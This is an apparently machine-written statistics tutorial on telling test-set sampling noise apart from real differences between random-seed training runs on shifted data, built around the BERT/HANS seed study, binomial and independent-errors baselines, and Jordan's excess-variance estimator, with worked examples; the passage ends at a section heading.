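# Separating test-set sampling noise from real differences between training runs on shifted data

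## Why runs with equal test accuracy can score differently on shifted data

A program that trains a neural network picks random starting values for some or all of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and shuffles the training examples into a random order. One integer, the random seed, controls these choices, so changing only the seed yields a different network from the same recipe. A *run* is one execution of a fixed recipe with one seed.

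Researchers usually grade a run by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. *Shifted accuracy* is accuracy on data from a different source, such as another hospital, another camera, or another type of sentence. Runs of the same recipe often have similar in-distribution accuracy but different shifted accuracy. Some of that difference may reflect real differences between the networks, and some may come from the test set, since a few hundred or a few thousand examples give only a rough estimate of accuracy.

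### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) probably gave the clearest demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the MNLI training set, which has about 393,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

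On 9,815 MNLI pairs that played no part in training, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

The shifted test was HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built to expose models that lean on word overlap. A model can do well on MNLI with the crude rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. HANS contains sentences on which that rule fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words match exactly. A model that follows the rule scores 0% on these subject-object swaps, and guessing scores 50%, because HANS merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment. The 100 runs came out like this on MNLI and on the five HANS subcases where word overlap misleads:

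| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The last column is the *spread*, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs on one fixed test set. A spread of 17 points matters for anyone who trains only once. The BERT model tested in the original HANS paper scored 0% on subject-object swaps, and a reader could fairly have concluded that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI cannot handle them, but a run with another seed might have scored 66%.

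### Underspecification

Runs can have equal accuracy on MNLI but different accuracy on HANS if many different solutions fit the training task about equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with similar expected error on the training distribution. This does harm when those predictors behave differently on other data. If in-distribution accuracy is the only check, nothing in the pipeline favours one of them over another, and incidental choices such as the seed determine which one it returns.

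Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pair $\beta = 1.3$, $D = 1$ and the pair $\beta = 0.4$, $D = 10$ both give growth of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well. The standard formula for the peak share of the population infected at one time, $1 - (1 + \ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$, gives about 3% for the first pair and 40% for the second.

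D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where a misleading feature improves in-distribution accuracy. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The best in-distribution predictor has to use the ink, so every run should fail in the same way once the ink is gone, which lowers the mean accuracy. Underspecification instead makes accuracy vary between runs. Results on HANS seem to show both effects. No run scored above 4% on passives, which looks like a preference that all the runs share, but accuracy on subject-object swaps varied widely with the seed.

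There is decent evidence that MNLI does not determine whether a model learns the word-overlap rule. In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate shortcut about negation. When they retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs, it did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, against 84.1% before. Some weights therefore do well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. But that experiment changed the training data, so it cannot show that the ordinary recipe ever gets near such weights. The evidence that the ordinary recipe produces different solutions comes from the 100-seed study. The study conjectures that the loss surface (training error as a function of the weights) has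 many low points that training reaches about equally easily, but it did not test this directly.

The result also held across several sets of pretrained weights. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times, fine-tuned each copy 20 times, and again found that MNLI accuracies were within about a point of each other while HANS accuracies varied widely. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07, so picking the run with the best MNLI accuracy would have done almost nothing to improve accuracy on HANS.

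### Three questions about one spread

Let $C_{ri}$ equal 1 if run $r$ gets example $i$ right and 0 if it does not. The run's accuracy on a test set of $n$ examples is the average, $A_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_{ri}$. The fixed test set is a sample from an *underlying distribution*, an unlimited supply of examples, and the run's *true accuracy* is its accuracy over that whole supply. The *variance* of $A_r$ is its average squared distance from the mean over runs, and the spread is the square root of the variance. The *covariance* of two examples is positive if runs that get one right tend to get the other right too, and zero if success on one is unrelated to success on the other.

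A hypothetical run with 190 correct answers on 1,000 subject-object swaps would be at the mean of the BERT runs, and another with 360 would be one standard deviation above it.

How do they differ on these exact sentences? By 170 correct answers. There is no error bar, because there is nothing to estimate: a BERT classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same pair. (Not every model does. Many language models sample their answers at random, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when its authors re-evaluated fixed models with 20 different seeds, worst on tests of 30 and 40 questions. In that study a "seed" is a repeat of the evaluation, and no retraining takes place.)

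The gap between the two runs would vary somewhat on new sentences of the same kind, because another 1,000 swaps would contain different nouns and verbs. If the sentences are independent draws, the standard error of the 17-point gap is roughly 2 points, so there would almost certainly still be a gap on new sentences. This sampling noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test sentences, and would vanish on an infinite test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that it accounts for nearly all of the spread in accuracy between runs for fully trained image classifiers on ordinary test data.

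In predicting how runs would differ under a new kind of shift, the relevant element of chance is which kind of shift the researcher happened to test. A set of 1,000 subject-object swaps therefore counts as a single observation, and adding 100,000 more swaps would not help. The BERT runs that differed so much on swaps barely differed on passives. In the larger replication, D'Amour and colleagues compared HANS with 11 other language-inference stress tests and got rank correlations between −0.1 and 0.2, so a run's rank on HANS was a very poor guide to its rank on the other tests.

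Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with an error bar meant for another. A 2-point standard error is right for a claim about fresh swap sentences, but it is irrelevant to a count of answers already collected and far too small for a claim about robustness in general.

### Why coin flips cannot explain HANS

To test whether sampling noise alone could explain the 17-point spread, suppose all 100 runs are equally good. Every run then has the same probability $p$ of answering any swap sentence correctly, and all answers are independent. A single answer, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, has variance $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of $n$ independent answers add up to $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is the total score divided by $n$, so its variance is $np(1-p)/n^2 = p(1-p)/n$, the *binomial baseline*.

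HANS has 1,000 examples per subcase. If every run answered each example independently with the same probability $p$ of being correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs would be largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 points. At the observed mean of 19%, it would be 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation is about 14 times that, and the variance is about 190 times the expected value. Among 100 such independent runs, the best and worst would typically be about 6 points apart, but McCoy and colleagues found a gap of 66 points. Differences in difficulty between sentences can't explain this, because with independent answers they only make the expected spread smaller.

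(MNLI makes a useful contrast. With 9,815 examples and 84% accuracy the baseline is 0.37 points, and 100 coin-flipping runs would typically span about 1.8 points. The real ones spanned 1.2. Nothing in the MNLI scores requires the runs to differ in true accuracy at all.)

What the coin-flip calculation leaves out is covariance. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, write the variance of accuracy across runs in full:

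$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

Assuming independence sets the second sum to zero. That sum has about half a million terms when $n$ is 1,000, so it can be large even if each term is small. If all the swap sentences were equally hard, an average correlation of 0.19 between pairs of them would raise the standard deviation from 1.2 points to 17. Zhou and colleagues trained their own BERT models and found that nearly all of the variance on HANS comes from the covariance term.

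### What the runs differ in

The spread in scores is far above the binomial baseline, so the runs really do differ, and they would differ again on new swap sentences. The spread does not establish McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that their models learned highly variable representations of syntax, though they may be right.

The swap sentences all share one template and differ only in their nouns and verbs, so a network might give them all nearly the same score for "entailment". If that score is close to the point where the network's answer flips, a slight change caused by the seed will flip the answer on hundreds of sentences at once. Two networks that compute almost the same thing could therefore have accuracies of 0% and 66%. A real difference in how they treat subjects and objects could also produce those accuracies.

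Other parts of HANS offer a partial check on whether the high-scoring runs were simply more likely to answer "non-entailment" whatever the sentence. If they were, they should do badly where entailment is correct. Every run scored between 93% and 98% on the entailed word-overlap sentences, which rules out a strong bias toward "non-entailment" on all sentences, but not a milder one. On entailed conjunctions, accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%. Whether the runs that scored lower there were the ones that scored higher on non-entailed conjunctions can't be determined from the minima and maxima. It could be checked with the run-by-run results, which McCoy and colleagues have released.

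For this sort of reason, D'Amour and colleagues look for more than a large spread in shifted scores. They also check whether in-distribution accuracy predicts those scores (if it does, the runs were never really tied), and whether the runs differ systematically, in a way that matters in the application. The size of the spread is the easiest of these to establish, and there was little doubt that it was large on HANS.

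### How far the BERT result carries

These 2019 experiments used a model that is now very old, and HANS is close to a worst case, so 17 points is a poor guess for the spread on any other shifted test. Most later measurements also show more spread on shifted data, but the numbers are smaller. Jordan estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy across 1,000 image classifiers at 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.26 points on a set of sketches. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, vary more across seeds as the shift gets larger. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points over 10 seeds, but it measures guarantees against small deliberate changes to an input, not performance on data from a new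 source.

Some of the recent evidence that runs vary more on shifted data is weak. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach, reports standard deviations across three seeds of 1.6 points in-distribution and 2.6 points on shifted tasks. If the true spreads were equal, two independent sets of three normally distributed scores would still show a ratio at least this large, in the same direction, more than a quarter of the time.

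## The spread a finite test set produces by itself

The binomial baseline, $p(1-p)/n$, is the usual estimate of how much accuracy varies by chance on a finite test set. It gives the right error bar for one network's accuracy, but it overstates the sampling noise in the spread between runs, sometimes by a factor of two or more in variance.

### The error bar on one network

In the HANS calculation, $p(1-p)/n$ was the variance of an average of $n$ coin flips. The formula also holds for a trained network, even though its answers aren't coin flips. If the network is fixed and $n$ test examples are drawn independently from the underlying distribution, each draw has probability $p$, the network's true accuracy, of being an example the network gets right. The number of correct answers therefore follows a binomial distribution exactly, even if some examples are far harder than others, because $p$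 already averages over the whole distribution.

The standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, is then:

| Test examples | True accuracy 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.89 | 2.31 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The standard error is large on very small tests. With 30 questions and 30% accuracy, it is 8.4 points, which is within the range that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found on repeated evaluation.

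A rough 95% interval runs from two standard deviations below the observed accuracy to two above. This approximation is poor near 0% and 100%. A network with 300 correct answers out of 300 has an estimated standard deviation of zero, which would imply that its true accuracy is certain. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. For $k$ correct answers out of $n$, the lower limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which $k$ or fewer would have that probability. With 300 out of 300, the lower limit solves $p^{300} = 0.025$, so the interval runs from 98.8% to 100%.

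This interval is called "exact" because it contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time for every $p$ and $n$. The actual rate is usually slightly above 95% because the number of correct answers has to be a whole number. At ordinary accuracies and sample sizes, the choice of method hardly matters. For 900 correct answers out of 1,000, Clopper-Pearson gives 88.0% to 91.8% and the rough method gives 88.1% to 91.9%.

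### Hard examples are hard for every run

Runs of a recipe normally share the same test set. If that set happens to contain many hard examples, every run's score goes down, and the differences between runs stay about the same. The binomial error bar includes the variation from drawing hard or easy examples, so it is too wide for the spread between runs.

To see how much too wide, let $p_i$ be the share of runs, over a very large number of them, that get example $i$ right, and let $p$ be the average of the $p_i$ over the test set. The variance of the $p_i$ is the average of $p_i^2$ minus $p^2$. So the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is $p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, equals $p - p^2 - \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$. Rearranged:

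$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The sum on the right measures how much runs disagree about individual examples. $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ measures how much examples differ in difficulty.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 examples, every run gets 800 right and 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. Mean accuracy is 85%, so the binomial baseline gives a standard deviation of 1.13 points. But only 100 examples can change between runs. The number of these a run gets right has a standard deviation of 5, or 0.5 points of accuracy. In the identity, the per-example binomial variance of 0.1275 splits into 0.025 for disagreement and 0.1025 for difficulty, so four fifths of it does not come from differences between runs.

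Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same identity for language models that sample their answers, splitting the total variance into "data variance", from the choice of questions, and "prediction variance", from the different answers a model gives to one question. Wang counts training seeds among the possible sources of prediction variance, and warns that repeated scores on a fixed set of questions cannot measure the data variance. An evaluator therefore needs the whole of $p(1-p)$ to judge how a model would do on fresh questions, but only the disagreement part to judge whether the spread between runs is surprising.

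This probably explains why the binomial formula has a good reputation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that it matched the observed standard deviation well on three classification tasks. But they redrew the data for every training run and tested each network on the examples left out of its own training sample, so differences in difficulty between test examples contributed to the spread. When they kept the data fixed and varied only the starting weights, the variance was generally less than half as large. That fits the identity, though redrawing the data also changed what the networks learned from, so the test examples may not account for all of the drop.

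### The independent-errors baseline

Dividing the disagreement part by $n$ gives the *independent-errors baseline* for the variance of accuracy across runs:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

This is also the first sum in the full variance formula from the HANS discussion, and the only part left when the covariances are zero. The independent-errors baseline is never larger than the binomial one, and the two are equal only if all examples are equally hard.

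"Independent" here means that once these averages are known, a run's failure on one image does not make the same run any more likely to fail on another. Most runs may still fail on the same hard images.

Jordan tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. He trained the same network 60,000 times, each for 64 passes through the training data. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a spread of 0.149 points. The independent-errors baseline predicts a spread of 0.145 points, and the binomial baseline predicts 0.230. Jordan reports that the binomial baseline overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5 (the rounded figures give 2.4). By the identity, about 60% of the binomial variance comes from differences in image difficulty that all the runs share.

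He also looked at individual pairs of images. For one pair, 36.2% of the runs got the first image right and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than 2 percentage points.

The baseline does not fit everything. After only 4 passes through the training data it predicts a spread of 0.22 points, but the actual spread was 0.56. This is how a useful baseline should behave, since networks that have barely trained may well differ in quality. (The excess over the baseline is the raw material for estimating the variance of true accuracy.)

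With few runs, the baseline needs a correction. If three runs all get an example right, their observed variance on it is zero, even though a fourth run might fail. Using the observed shares from $R$ runs as the $p_i$ gives a baseline that is, on average, $(R-1)/R$ of its true value, or a third too small for three runs. Multiplying by $R/(R-1)$ corrects this bias, which is negligible with 60,000 runs.

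For models that sample their answers, part of the spread would appear without any retraining, and that part can be large. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines labels that sort problems by difficulty according to a language model's sampled answers. With 32 answers per problem, the labels from models trained with different seeds differed on about 25% of the problems that either model had put in a given category. Labels from two sets of answers sampled from one fixed model differed on about 20%, so resampling alone reproduces roughly 81% of the apparent seed effect. With 128 answers per problem, it still reproduced 74%. A simple binomial model predicted the agreement between the fixed model's two sets of labels to within 0.004.

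The share is smaller in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents trained by trial and error in small grid worlds. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance in final test success between seeds for a network with memory and 37% for one without. Turning the score into a pass or fail evidently makes the noise much worse. Noise made up 76% of the variance in the verdict on whether a run had learned the task, and replaying the same saved networks with new random numbers changed that verdict for 8 of 30 runs.

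### Predicting the noise from the error rate

Computing the independent-errors baseline requires the individual answers of several runs. For two-class tasks, Jordan derives a shortcut that uses only the error rate. It relies on *class-wise calibration*, a property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. Under this property, if we take all the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% of them really are cats.

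Pick a run at random and test it on this group. It is wrong if it answers "cat" for a non-cat, which has probability $0.3 \times 0.7$, or "not cat" for a cat, which has probability $0.7 \times 0.3$. Its error rate is therefore 42%. On each image, the variance of its answer across runs is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, exactly half the error rate. The same holds for any share $q$, where the error rate is $2q(1-q)$ and the variance $q(1-q)$. Averaged over all groups, the variance per example is half the overall error rate, so the sampling variance of accuracy is

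$$\frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

Any variance in true accuracy adds to this. For a calibrated two-class task with 10% error and 10,000 test examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for the binomial baseline.

To test the formula, Jordan turned CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks by dividing its ten classes into two groups, which can be done in 511 ways. The formula fitted the observed results with an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit), and its mean squared error in predicting the variance was 70 times smaller than the binomial formula's. However, all 511 tasks use the same photographs, so they provide much less evidence than 511 independent tests would.

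With $k$ classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance, $\text{error}/(nk)$. On ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10, this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half of what Jordan observed.

Networks tend to be calibrated on data like their training data, but there is no general reason for calibration to survive a shift. Suppose that on shifted data 30% of runs still answer "cat" for some group of images, but 60% of the group are now cats. The variance per image is still 0.21. The error rate is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 54\%$, so the formula predicts a variance of 0.27, which is too high. If only 10% are cats, it predicts 0.17, which is too low.

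Some shifted test sets rule out calibration. Every subject-object swap in HANS has the label "non-entailment", so calibrated runs would always answer "non-entailment" and make no errors. More generally, $2q(1-q)$ is never above one half, so a two-class recipe with more than 50% error cannot be calibrated on that data.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) appears to contain a real case of this. The benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on data such as medical records and surveys. On a loan repayment task, eight of the twelve methods scored exactly 74.5% in-distribution and 43.1% on shifted data. Those are the shares of negative cases in the two test sets, so these models probably answered "no" every time. If all runs of a method did that, the spread would be zero, but the formula gives 0.64 points on the 6,914 shifted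 cases. The shift doesn't fully explain this mismatch, since a model that always answers "no" is badly calibrated in-distribution too. On shifted data it is safer to compute the independent-errors baseline from the actual answers, which doesn't require calibration.

### The gap between the best run and the worst

Many papers report the gap between the best and worst run. This gap is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is about 1.7 standard deviations with 3 runs, 3.1 with 10 and 5.0 with 100. A group that trains a recipe 100 times should therefore expect a gap about three times as large as a group that trains the same recipe 3 times.

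In some well-known results, the gap between the best and worst runs is close to what the standard deviation and the number of runs would predict. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites an experiment by Picard in which 50 ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a gap of 0.5 between best and worst. The expected gap for 50 runs is about 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.45 points. Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs had a gap of 1.4 points, where normally distributed scores with the same spread would typically give about 1.3. He also found seeds that scored above 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than the average network, but a few such runs are to be expected among 60,000.

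A large gap between only a few runs is more informative. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek with three different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions, without random sampling of answers. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 7.7. They compare this gap with a sampling error of ±3.4 points and conclude that training variation is roughly twice as large.

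That comparison mixes two kinds of number. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is the figure to compare with 4.4. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the best and worst of three runs would be at least 7.7 points apart less than 1% of the time, and the noise on a fixed set of questions should be smaller still if errors are independent. The conclusion that the runs differ by more than independent errors would explain therefore looks right, and may be understated. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three goes wrong like this, but they have seen it happen only once.

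### Do overlapping intervals mean that the seed has no effect?

A common check for seed effects is to see whether the 95% intervals around each run's accuracy overlap. Gardner and colleagues did this for five methods on three of their tasks, with three seeds each. They report that the Clopper-Pearson intervals overlapped in all but four cases, although they list five exceptions, and conclude that the seed makes a minimal difference.

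Their results on the shifted test sets show the problem with this. In the table, FT-Transformer and MLP are neural networks, and LightGBM is based on decision trees.

| Task | Shifted test cases | Method | Accuracy with each seed | Gap | Do all three intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 1,352 | FT-Transformer | 85.9%, 85.0%, 83.0% | 2.9 points | Yes |
| Hypertension | 518,622 | MLP | 58.3%, 59.7%, 59.8% | 1.5 points | No |
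| Hypertension | 518,622 | FT-Transformer | 60.4%, 59.4%, 59.5% | 1.0 points | No |
| Hypertension | 518,622 | LightGBM | 63.4%, 63.6%, 62.8% | 0.8 points | No |

The largest gap passes the check, but the smaller ones fail it. The intervals extend about 2 points on either side for College Scorecard and just over 0.1 for Hypertension, so whether they overlap depends mainly on the size of the test set. On the one very large test set, three of the five methods had a seed whose interval did not overlap those of the other two seeds. These results only weakly support the claim that seeds hardly matter.

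Checking whether 95% intervals overlap is also a much stricter test than it looks, and it can easily miss a real difference. Two accuracies whose intervals just touch are 3.9 standard errors apart. With separate test sets, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 180 comparisons. On a shared test set it would do so less often, because both networks are tested on the same hard examples. Wang found that, for many pairs of language models, the variance of the gap was about half of what separate test sets would give. By that rule of thumb, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 comparisons.

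If two runs' intervals are far apart on half a million cases, and the cases are independent draws, the runs almost certainly differ in true accuracy. But the random seed alone may not explain the difference. In this experiment each new seed also restarted a search over 100 hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate), so the runs for the three seeds may have used different settings.

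The choice of baseline affects whether sampling noise plausibly explains the 2.9-point gap on College Scorecard. The three scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with a binomial baseline of 1.0. If that baseline were right, three equally good networks would vary at least this much about one time in ten. If the independent-errors variance is 2.5 times smaller than the binomial variance, as on CIFAR-10, the probability drops to about one in 300. Determining which baseline is more accurate would require knowing which cases each network got wrong.

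## Estimating the variance that sampling noise does not explain

A record of which examples each run got right is enough to estimate how much the runs differ in true accuracy. The estimate, called the *excess variance*, is roughly the observed variance across runs minus the independent-errors baseline. Jordan proved that, after a small correction, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many test sets equals the variance of true accuracy.

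### Where the formula comes from

Write $V$ for the observed variance of accuracy across runs and $D$ for the independent-errors baseline. The full variance formula from the HANS discussion then reads

$$V = D + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

where the sum counts each pair of examples twice, once in each order.

The variance of true accuracy has a simpler form, the average covariance between runs' scores on two examples drawn independently from the underlying distribution. A run's score on an example (1 or 0), minus the share of runs that get that example right, averages over the distribution to the run's true accuracy minus the mean true accuracy. The square of this average equals the average product of the differences over all pairs of examples, and averaging each product over runs gives a covariance. Per-example variances do not contribute, because two draws from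 an unlimited supply practically never land on the same example.

A test set contains $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different examples, and their average covariance is an unbiased estimate of that quantity. By the formula above, the covariances add up to $n^2(V-D)$. Dividing by the number of pairs gives Jordan's estimator:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(V - D)$$

The factor $n/(n-1)$ hardly matters with 10,000 examples. This form is the better one to program, because the pairwise version in Jordan's appendix mistakenly counts every pair twice but divides by the number of pairs counted once, which doubles the estimate.

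With only a few runs, both $V$ and the per-example variances inside $D$ should have $R-1$ in the denominator, where $R$ is the number of runs. The baseline needed the same correction earlier.

### A worked example

Here are three invented runs on eight examples, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Ex. 6 | Ex. 7 | Ex. 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
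| Run A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 87.5% |
| Run B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Run C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |

The accuracies are 0.25 above the mean, at the mean and 0.25 below it, so $V = (0.0625 + 0 + 0.0625)/2 = 0.0625$, which is a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

On examples 1, 2 and 8, all runs agree, so the variance is zero. On each of the other five, one run differs from the other two, which gives a variance of $\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$. The variances sum to 5/3, and dividing by $8^2$ gives $D = 0.026$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 16.1 points.

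The excess variance is $\frac{8}{7}(0.0625 - 0.0260) = 0.0417$. Its square root, 20.4 points, is the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy. Standard deviations don't subtract, so 25 minus 16.1 would be wrong.

### The same number from an analysis of variance

A two-way analysis of variance splits the variation in such a table into differences between runs, differences between examples, and a residual. The *mean square* of each part is its sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom.

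The mean square for runs is $nV$, which is 0.5 in the example. Within the examples, the total sum of squares is $(R-1)n^2D$. Runs account for $(R-1)nV$ of that and the residual is what remains, with $(R-1)(n-1)$ degrees of freedom. The residual mean square is therefore

$$\frac{n^2D - nV}{n-1}$$

or $(1.667 - 0.5)/7 = 0.167$. The standard estimate of the run component is the difference between the two mean squares, divided by $n$. That is $(0.5 - 0.167)/8 = 0.0417$, the same as before, and substituting the general expressions gives $\frac{n}{n-1}(V-D)$ exactly.

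This makes the estimator easy to extend. *Memory or a Clock?* uses an analysis of variance with three factors, which are training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations. With $M$ maps and $K$ evaluations of each saved network, it estimates the seed component by subtracting the mean square for the seed-by-map interaction from the mean square for seeds and dividing the difference by $MK$. With one evaluation per network, this reduces to the formula above. The seed component can be estimated without repeated evaluations, but they are needed to tell whether the residual comes from random answers or from some seeds producing networks that do better on particular maps.

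If we treat runs as pupils and examples as exam questions, the excess variance divided by the observed variance is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a 1937 measure of how reliably an exam ranks pupils. The coefficient is 0.67 for the invented table, so by this estimate about two thirds of the variance in these scores would remain if the test set had unlimited similar examples.

### Could independent errors explain the spread?

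The excess variance is an estimate of size. To test whether it could plausibly be zero, one option is Cochran's Q, a statistic from 1950 for comparing several yes-or-no treatments on the same subjects. Here the runs are the treatments and the test examples are the subjects. If run $r$ gets $S_r$ examples right, the mean of these totals is $\bar S$, and $K_i$ runs get example $i$ right, then

$$Q = \frac{R(R-1)\sum_r (S_r - \bar S)^2}{\sum_i K_i(R-K_i)}$$

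The totals in the table are 7, 5 and 3, and their squared deviations add up to 8. Each of the five contested examples contributes $1 \times 2 = 2$ to the denominator, so $Q = 3 \times 2 \times 8/10 = 4.8$.

Now divide by $R-1$. The sum in the numerator is $(R-1)n^2V$, and the sum in the denominator is $R(R-1)n^2D$. Everything else cancels:

$$\frac{Q}{R-1} = \frac{V}{D}$$

In the example, both sides equal 2.4. This ratio should be about 1 if the runs are equally good and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, and with many test examples, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom, so the probability of a value of 4.8 or more is 9%. Eight test examples are too few to trust that approximation.

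A permutation test avoids the approximation. It shuffles the ones and zeros among the runs, separately for each example. Example 3 still has two correct answers and one wrong one, but which run got it wrong is now random. Shuffling preserves each example's difficulty and removes any tendency for one run to be correct more often than the others. The test then recomputes the variance of the run accuracies and repeats the process. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this variance is at least as large as in the real table.

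The invented table is small enough to count every case. Each contested example has three possible arrangements, so there are $3^5 = 243$ tables. Of these, 30 have a variance at least as large as the original, which gives a p-value of 0.12. Even though run A got more than twice as many answers right as run C, chance produces at least this much variation about one time in eight.

The shuffle should stay within each example, because shuffling all 24 entries together would also erase the differences in difficulty. That would bring back the binomial baseline, so the test would overestimate the variation due to chance and could miss real differences. D'Amour and colleagues describe their permutation test as a comparison with errors "randomly distributed between predictors", which most naturally means the within-example version. They treat its p-values as descriptive statistics.

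### Do lucky runs stay lucky?

The split-half check needs no formula. It tests whether the runs that do well on one half of the test set also do well on the other. A high score should carry over if it reflects higher true accuracy, but not if it comes from independent errors.

The covariance between a run's two half-scores, averaged over all ways of dividing the test set equally, is identical to Jordan's estimator of the excess variance. No example belongs to both halves, so the covariance for one split is an average of covariances between different examples, and it covers only the pairs that the split separates. Averaging over all the splits covers every pair evenly. In the invented table, splitting odd from even examples gives a covariance of 0.0417, which happens to match the full estimate, while putting examples 3, 4, 5 and 8 in one half gives exactly zero. A single split is easy to plot,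 but it is better to use all the pairs when estimating the excess variance.

Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into odd and even halves of 5,000 each and scored 60,000 networks on both. After 4 passes through the training data, the two scores were strongly correlated. After 64 passes, the correlation had almost disappeared, and the best network on the first half did not beat the average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

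Even a gain of 0.02 points is more than the roughly 0.007 points that Jordan's own estimate of the excess variance implies for normally distributed scores. Chance variation among the runs can't explain the difference, because a quarter of 60,000 runs is too large a sample. The odd-even split may have a larger covariance than a typical split. Either way, choosing a seed by its test score would gain almost nothing.

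### Trying the tools on unshifted data

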